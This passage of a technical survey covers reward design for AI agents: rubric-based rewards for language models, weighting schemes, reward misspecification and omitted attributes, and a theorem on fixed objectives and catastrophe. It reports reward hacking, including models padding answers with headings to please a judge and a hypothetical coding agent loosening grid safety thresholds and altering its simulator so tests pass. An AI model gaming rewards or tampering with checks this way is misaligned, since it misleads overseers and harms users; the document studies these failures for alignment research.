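By the dominance theorem, an increasing network has to rank trip A above trip B, but it can rank C above or below B. With many attributes, the constraint determines the order of few pairs, and the network has to learn the rest from data. The constraint is most useful where data are sparse, because it prevents the network from ranking a dominated outcome above the one that dominates it merely because the training data included nothing similar. The inputs also have to be attributes with directions. Lichtenberg and Şimşek doubt that the idea extends to networks that process images, where a higher pixel value is neither good nor bad.

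### Points for and against an answer

Developers of language models face a similar problem when no program can check whether an answer is right. Many now use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. A second language model, the judge, marks which criteria an answer meets. Each criterion is an attribute, usually with two levels, and the points assigned to it are its signed weight.

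HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Helpful behaviour earns points and harmful advice loses them. The score is

(points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of the positive points available).

Suppose a conversation has 20 possible positive points and 20 possible penalty points. An answer that earns 12 points and loses 8 to penalties scores 4/20 = 20%, while an empty answer scores 0%.

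Descriptions of the scoring differ on how to handle negative scores. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises each negative score to zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) averages the conversations first and then limits the average to between 0 and 1. For two conversations with scores of −50% and 90%, the first method gives 45% and the second gives 20%. If the scores were used as rewards, raising each negative score to zero would mean that training did not favor a poor answer over a dangerous one.

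A designer can also recode each penalty as credit for avoiding the bad behaviour, so that every criterion describes something good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and reports that all scores rise. In the example, the answer now gets (12 + 12)/40 = 60% and the empty answer 50%. Every score is half the old one plus 50%, so the order of answers to this prompt stays the same. But the multiplier, here one half, depends on how many penalty points a rubric contains, so prompts with many penalties now count for less. This can change the ranking of policies (see the previous section). GRPO's rescaling of rewards removes this difference in weight between prompts.

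Some failures are too serious to penalize with only a deduction. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed violation cancels the credit for the answer and for the positive criteria, so meeting more criteria can't make up for it.

### A weighted sum or one overall judgement

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned such lists into training rewards. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two versions of the reward. In the explicit version, a judge checked each criterion separately and the reward was a weighted average, with weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four labels. In the implicit version, the judge saw the whole list and gave the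 answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

Training on the single rating did best overall. On HealthBench, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training on a judge's rating without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that the fixed weighted sum gave more control but could be brittle. The single rating also depends on exchange rates, but they are inside the judge, where the designer can't read or set them.

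In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, they removed parts of the rubric:

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| All criteria, with labels | 37.2% |
| Without importance labels | 38.8% |
| Without pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Keeping the less important criteria helped, but labeling each criterion by importance did not. Gunjal and colleagues consider the effects of these labels and of pitfall criteria minimal, and suggest that a language model may be poor at predicting which mistakes matter.

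The wording of the pitfalls may also have caused trouble. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrased pitfalls positively for the weighted sum, so that avoiding a mistake earns credit, but they print two sample rubrics whose pitfalls are worded in opposite ways. The medical one describes a failure, not mentioning the risks of overcorrection, while the scientific one says that the answer "must not" make a certain assumption. Both have a weight of −1. Applied literally, this weight would penalize the scientific answer for avoiding the mistake, and a positive weight would reward the medical answer for making it. Designers usually know which behaviour is bad, but they can still give it the wrong sign.

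### Equal and tuned weights in 2026

Several studies have since tested whether better weights improve a rubric. *Not All Criteria Matter* gives an example in which equal weights score a wrong answer about the capital of France above a right one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. The paper's pairwise method assigns the same fixed ratio of importance to every judgement that one criterion matters more than another. With a ratio of 2, three criteria in decreasing order of importance get weights of about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20.

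The table shows how often each kind of weighting picked the preferred answer from a pair. All the methods used the same criteria and the same verdicts.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights stated directly by a model | Less weight on overlapping criteria | Weights from pairwise judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
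| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

Asking a model for numerical weights barely improved on equal weights. Pairwise judgements added 1.3 to 4.2 points, and accuracy changed little with the ratio once it was at least 2. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from the order of the criteria, not the exact weights. The researchers chose the ratio separately for each benchmark, which probably inflates the results slightly. Giving overlapping criteria less weight, without judging their importance, achieved nearly two-thirds of the average gain. Equal weights count a property several times if several criteria describe it, a problem similar to the attribute splitting described in an earlier section.

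The pairwise weights also helped in training. On a benchmark that corrects for the length of answers, a small model from the Qwen2.5 family won 16.7% of comparisons before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with the pairwise weights. For a newer Qwen3 model, the figures were 42.1%, 43.7% and 46.4%.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that criteria with equal weights may not have equal influence. Their judges give each criterion a continuous score that measures how much more likely the judge is to answer "yes" than "no". The gap between the scores of good and bad answers is wider on criteria the judge is very sure about than on those it is hesitant about. A criterion's influence is its weight times this gap. With one judge, the gap averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so some criteria counted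 more than twice as much as others despite having equal weights.

Rescaling every criterion to the same gap reduced the share of answer sets that the reward ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. It also magnifies the judge's errors where the judge is uncertain. Limiting extreme scores instead increased the share to 77.2%. Training with these limited scores raised a writing score from 43.3 to 52.2, while training with the unmodified scores raised it to 45.8.

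Fan and colleagues also compared equal weights with the benchmark's official importance weights and with positive weights that a small network learned from labelled examples. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, the official weights improved the ranking in four, worsened it in four and made no difference in two. The learned weights improved it in nine. These results don't show that importance is irrelevant, because the "correct" ranking counted how many criteria each answer met, so the official weights could help only by accident. The learned weights could help by compensating for the judge's errors.

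Other systems fix the signs of the weights and adjust their sizes. In *Focal Reward* (2026), a language model sets nonnegative weights that add up to 1 for each prompt, and training can then modify them. *MetaRubric* (2026) gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model still fails, within limits that preserve the rubric's priorities. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) starts from a list of 329 behaviours and fits a weighted sum to a language model's rankings of answers. For two of the three models tested, the resulting reward agreed with established reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness about as often as those reward models agreed with each other. Fitted weights can have the wrong sign when behaviours overlap, so a designer who knows the correct directions should check the signs or use a penalty like STEW's.

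### When changing the weights is not enough

A weighted sum lets many minor criteria make up for a missing essential one, and a model in training can exploit this, as the next section describes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether different weights would help by training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and changing only how the reward combined the criteria. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states that the user needs emergency care.

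| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Reweighting the criteria made no real difference, but grouping them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Grouping preserves every sign, because meeting another criterion never lowers the reward, but the reward is no longer additive. In a group of three criteria, meeting the first earns points only if the answer also meets the other two. If the model meets each of those two 90% of the time, independently, meeting the first adds 81% of the group's points on average. If it meets each only 20% of the time, meeting the first adds 4%. The designer of the medical rubric apparently had preferences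 more like safety × speed than safety + speed.

Even so, no version restored appropriateness to its level before training, partly because the reward still adds up the groups. The form of the reward mattered less in science, where grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. In writing, the ordinary weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. A designer can therefore reasonably start with a sum but should test it on criteria the reward leaves out.

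Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use a model that is increasing in every criterion without treating the points as given. Item response theory comes from the scoring of exams. In its usual two-parameter form, an answer of quality q meets a criterion with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(q − b))),

where b is the criterion's difficulty and a, its discrimination, measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. If a is positive for every criterion, better answers are more likely to meet each one. The reward is the estimate of q that best fits the judge's verdicts.

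For a fixed list of criteria, this estimate ranks answers in the same order as the sum of the discriminations, a, over the criteria each answer meets. This is because the only term in the log-likelihood that involves both the verdicts and q is q times that sum. Difficulty changes the distances between answers but not their order.

Training with the method gave scores that averaged 1.7 points higher than standard GRPO across four data sets. With only the most informative half of the criteria, scores stayed within 0.1 points of GRPO with the full list. But the weights now measure how informative a criterion is about overall quality, not how important it is. When someone has chest pain, advice to call an ambulance may be the most important part of an answer, yet its presence may indicate little about the quality of the rest. A designer who wants to give that criterion priority has to specify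 this separately.

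## How a correctly signed reward can still fail

A reward can train an agent to behave badly even if every attribute has the right sign. The weights may be wrong, or the designer may have left out an attribute. The agent may also find outcomes so unusual that an attribute's preferred direction reverses, or learn to raise a measurement without improving the thing it measures.

### Wrong weights

Wrong weights do limited damage if the reward includes every attribute. Suppose value is a weighted sum of scores that are never negative, and no exchange rate in the reward is off by more than a factor of k. The outcome with the highest reward is then worth at least 1/k of the best available outcome. To see why, scale the reward so that each of its weights lies between the true weight and k times the true weight. Let x be the best outcome and y the one the agent chooses. Then

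true value of y ≥ (reward of y)/k ≥ (reward of x)/k ≥ (true value of x)/k.

However, the baseline for value in this guarantee is an outcome that scores zero on every attribute, and that outcome may be far worse than doing nothing. The driving rewards in the first section had the right signs, but most of them still ranked crashing halfway through a trip above staying parked.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) compared wrong weights with other errors in the reward. The researchers wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting pandemic rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward, made the agents' networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, and scored the agents with the true reward.

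| Error | Example | Rewards tested | True reward fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong attributes | Average speed instead of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near a merge | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five failures, behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. When the reward was average speed, small networks let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This let the many cars on the highway drive faster, which raised the average speed. But the average commute time also rose, because the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

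The table covers only network size, so it makes wrong weights look safer than they are. In Riverraid, a reward that gave too little weight to smooth flying caused no trouble as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell.

In most of the failures, the flawed reward was still positively correlated with the true one across trajectories. A designer who checks a reward only on ordinary trajectories can therefore miss the problem. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of the three detectors they highlighted scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

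One of the failures depends on whose preferences count. Larger agents in the insulin task lowered the patient's health risk, for which they were rewarded, but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they assumed the true reward reflected the preferences of a patient who mainly wants to save money.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used three of these tasks to test EARS. In the pandemic task, Pan and colleagues' flawed reward ignored the political cost of strict rules when few people are visibly ill. Rewards that include this cost were hard to recover. A language model given a description like one a careful stakeholder might write produced rewards with an average trajectory alignment coefficient of −0.37, and EARS did no better, at −0.43. The negative scores mean that both ranked more pairs of trajectories backwards than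 correctly.

### Missing attributes

Leaving an attribute out of the reward gives it a weight of zero. Its exchange rates are then wrong by an infinite factor, and the guarantee above no longer applies.

Dropping safety from the reward does little harm when the agent can choose only among the four delivery trips. With weights of 2 on speed and 1 on cheapness, A scores 22, C 21, D 17 and B 16. The least safe trip, C, moves from last place to second, but A still ranks first. Dropping safety does more harm when the agent can look for new trips. Suppose that each score runs from 0 to 10 and the agent can find any trip whose squared scores add up to at most 181. All four trips are within this limit, and A is exactly on it. The table shows what an agent would choose under three rewards, and what each choice is worth to a designer with weights of 3, 2 and 1.

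| Weight on safety in the reward | Trip chosen (safety, speed, cheapness) | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (correct) | (10, 8.0, 4.0) | 50.1 |
| 1 | (6.4, 10, 6.4) | 45.5 |
| 0 | (0, 10, 9) | 29 |

The designer loses 9% of the achievable value if the reward gives safety a third of its proper weight, and 42% if the reward leaves safety out. In the second case, the agent gives up safety completely.

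*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this happens in general. In its model, a person's utility rises with each of L attributes, but the reward depends on only J < L of them. The attributes compete for a shared resource, so raising one uses some of the resource and lowering one frees some. The agent raises the reward as far as it can.

If the agent settles at some final state, every unnamed attribute is at its minimum there. If safety, for example, were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise speed. That would increase the reward, so the agent would not have settled.

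How bad this is depends on how low the omitted attribute's minimum is and on how the person values trade-offs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an exact condition for when optimizing any reward that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that the attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a bounded set, so that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. If the condition does not hold, there is at least one incomplete reward for which this does not happen.

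For example, suppose that speed + safety can be at most 10, and that the designer also values trips by speed + safety. An agent with a reward for speed alone can exchange safety for speed forever without changing the total, so it does no harm. The condition fails here because trips worth exactly 10 include ones with enormous speed and hugely negative safety. It typically holds when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as

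(utility gained from a small increase) / (resource used by that increase).

The condition holds if utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute rises, and the resources needed to increase an attribute never become negligible.

The model's most questionable assumption is that lowering an unnamed attribute always allows the named ones to increase. A vehicle that crashes does not arrive, so a reward for quick arrival alone would still protect safety to some extent. The attributes most at risk are those that the named ones do not depend on. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommendation system optimizes advertising revenue and engagement quality, while content diversity and community well-being decline. Well-being is also the hardest of the four to measure, which is a common reason for leaving an attribute out.

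### Protecting what the reward leaves out

One remedy is to have the agent keep the unnamed attributes at their current levels. Any gain in reward is then a gain in utility, as long as the reward values the named attributes correctly at those levels. An agent that starts from trip B, which has utility 37, and keeps safety at 7 would move to about (7, 10, 5.7), which has utility 46.7. Without the restriction, it would end up at (0, 10, 9), which has utility 29. But the agent must know which attributes to hold fixed, and nobody has listed them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

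Another remedy is to update the reward as the agent works. This cannot help if the agent might destroy a large amount of safety for a tiny gain in speed, in which case the best plan is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* agent, which lowers unnamed attributes only as far as it needs to. They prove that if the reward names the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, a small enough improvement in reward also improves utility.

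At trip A, the sensitivities are 3/18 for safety, 2/16 for speed and 1/12 for cheapness. A designer who can name only two attributes should therefore name safety and speed. As safety improves, its sensitivity falls, so the designer has to recheck the sensitivities and perhaps name a different pair. Improvement continues until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, provided the agent changes things slowly relative to the designer's updates to the reward.

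Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If utility has diminishing returns and resource costs are nondecreasing, the process converges to the best possible state when the agent holds the unnamed attributes fixed and the designer always names the most and least sensitive attributes. But the designer must know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those that were too hard to put in the reward.

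*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this situation with business contracts. Covering every possibility in a contract is usually impossible or too costly, so the parties sometimes leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. A reward designer can likewise plan for revisions from the start.

### Directions that hold only in the usual range

Suppose a customer gets home at 5 pm, and all the trips the designer has looked at arrive between 5:10 and 6:00. In every pair of these trips, the earlier arrival is better, so a reward for early arrival ranks the whole sample correctly and has a trajectory alignment coefficient of 1. But this reward is always highest for the earliest arrival the agent can achieve. Once the agent is fast enough to arrive at 4:30, it earns more reward than any trip in the sample, even though the parcel is left outside until the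 customer gets home.

Early in training, the reward and the true value rise together, so the designer sees only improvement. To find the problem, the designer has to ask about trips more extreme than any in the sample, because more comparisons between ordinary trips would not reveal it. One advantage of imaginary outcomes is that they allow such questions.

Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, show how such reversals affect dominance. They constructed six design problems, each with two measurements, and tested whether discarding dominated options can also discard the best one. They made the test lenient by trying all four combinations of "more is better" and "less is better" and keeping any option that was undominated under at least one. The best option survived in the problem where each measurement had a constant direction. In the other five, at least one measurement had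 an intermediate ideal level, and the best option survived in only two.

A version of one of these failures occurs with the cut flowers from an earlier section, which keep best at 5°C. Suppose cheaper is always better, and the vehicle can keep any temperature from −5°C to 15°C at any price. The best trip has the lowest price and a temperature of 5°C. It is dominated by the cheapest trip at 15°C if the designer says that warmer is better, and by the cheapest trip at −5°C if the designer says that colder is better.

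A group of people can lack a direction even if each member has one. Suppose an operator wants faster deliveries and a resident wants slower traffic. With speed x between 0 and 1, let the operator's satisfaction be √x and the resident's 1 − x², with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted total is 0.4 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 1, but about 0.72 at x = 0.52. If both preferences were linear, the total would be too, and the best speed would be at one end. Özer and Wolfert change only the shapes of two such preferences between their last two problems, and dominance keeps the best option in the first problem but discards it in the second.

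These examples are consistent with the dominance theorem, because the theorem requires directions that hold everywhere. Recoding temperature as distance from 5°C makes the best trip dominate all the others. The designer can treat the operator's satisfaction and the resident's satisfaction as separate directed attributes. The best compromise is then undominated, because an option that improved one person's satisfaction without lowering the other's would have a higher total.

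Özer and Wolfert recommend skipping dominance and maximizing the weighted total directly, using a method that Wolfert helped develop. This finds the best option by construction, but a designer who knows only directions can't use it, because it requires every weight and curve. They also note that their six problems do not show how often dominance discards the best option in practice.

### Scores that rise without the quality

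A measurement can also go up while the thing it stands for stays the same or gets worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this by splitting the reward into two parts:

reward = α × true quality + (1 − α) × spurious feature,

where α is between 0 and 1. Even with α = 0.8, a change that lowers true quality by 1 and raises the spurious feature by 10 increases the reward by 1.2. Training will favour the change if the spurious feature is that much easier to raise.

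Rubric-based rewards for language models can fail in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or the answer may meet every criterion and still be bad. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures both. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading models check the results.

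To measure judging errors, they looked at criteria that the judge had just started to credit and counted how often all three checkers disagreed with the judge. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The kinds of errors were similar throughout. The judge credited answers that met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required point, or mentioned the right topic without making the right claim.

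A better judge did not solve the other problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

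The rubrics' weighting may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it can go wrong. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, but a slightly smaller share of the second kind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this result when the reward does not name conciseness and conciseness competes with completeness. However, the evidence is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether adding penalties would fix the problem.

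In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a different remedy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and graded it on a separate benchmark with both the training judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

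Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable, and the relative weights don't change on average. But an answer that depends on one criterion is no longer rewarded reliably, while an answer that is better in many ways usually is. Leaving out about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average late score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers led to a worse score in medicine, 27.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

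Stopping near the peak would avoid much of the decline, but the training judge's score doesn't show when the peak occurs. The earlier study found a signal for when to stop that doesn't require a second judge. The model writes answers while seeing the rubric, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without it. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three checkers' score was highest. Instead of stopping early, *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric's defects before training, and *MetaRubric* revises the criteria during training as the model's errors appear.

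### Whether fixed objectives lead to catastrophe

Most of these failures are harmless or easy to correct once someone notices them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that this will change as agents become more capable. The paper considers objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent reaches them. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then finds the policy that maximizes it.

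In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but could not list every such trick in advance.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. An agent that acts without any knowledge achieves little but also does little harm, so it leaves the designer roughly where they started. A highly capable agent with a random goal may rearrange the world in pursuit of it, which they assume is much worse. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two. They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires the reward to contain at least

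(1/p) × D(V†, ε)

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The number ε is close to the value that the random goal achieves. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities V† and ε, which grows as ε approaches zero.

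The factor 1/p arises because any single safe outcome may be unattainable. The agent therefore needs a list of safe outcomes, and the less likely each one is to be attainable, the longer the list must be. If V† is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. No designer could write that much by hand, but developers train language models on far more text. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be much larger, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes in the coding example. That figure is a rough illustration, so the theorem alone does not establish that the requirement is too large to meet.

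The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning one value gives no information about another. This excludes what a designer who knows directions knows, because a direction such as "fewer collisions are better, other things equal" ranks an enormous number of pairs at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that grouping may not reduce the requirement much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But they still assume that the groups are independent of each other, whereas a direction links outcomes across all groups. They leave other kinds of generalization to future work.

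The theorem is therefore more relevant to outcomes where the designer's attributes and directions are unreliable, such as extreme outcomes or those that differ on attributes nobody has listed. A capable agent is more likely to reach such outcomes. The theorem does not apply where the attributes and directions are reliable.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, under a mild condition. For any limit on how much information the reward can contain, there is a reward within that limit that, with the right amount of optimization, produces an agent that does better than one that knows nothing. Developers already limit optimization by stopping training early or penalizing departures from a model's original behaviour. The theorem does not provide a way to find the right amount, and limiting an agent's capabilities also limits how useful it can be. Marklund and colleagues therefore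 suggest that agents keep learning what the designer wants while they work, much like the updates in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

They say their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. But they acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and deploy a model that no longer learns, and that such a model is not explicitly maximizing an objective. They leave open whether it would behave as if it were.
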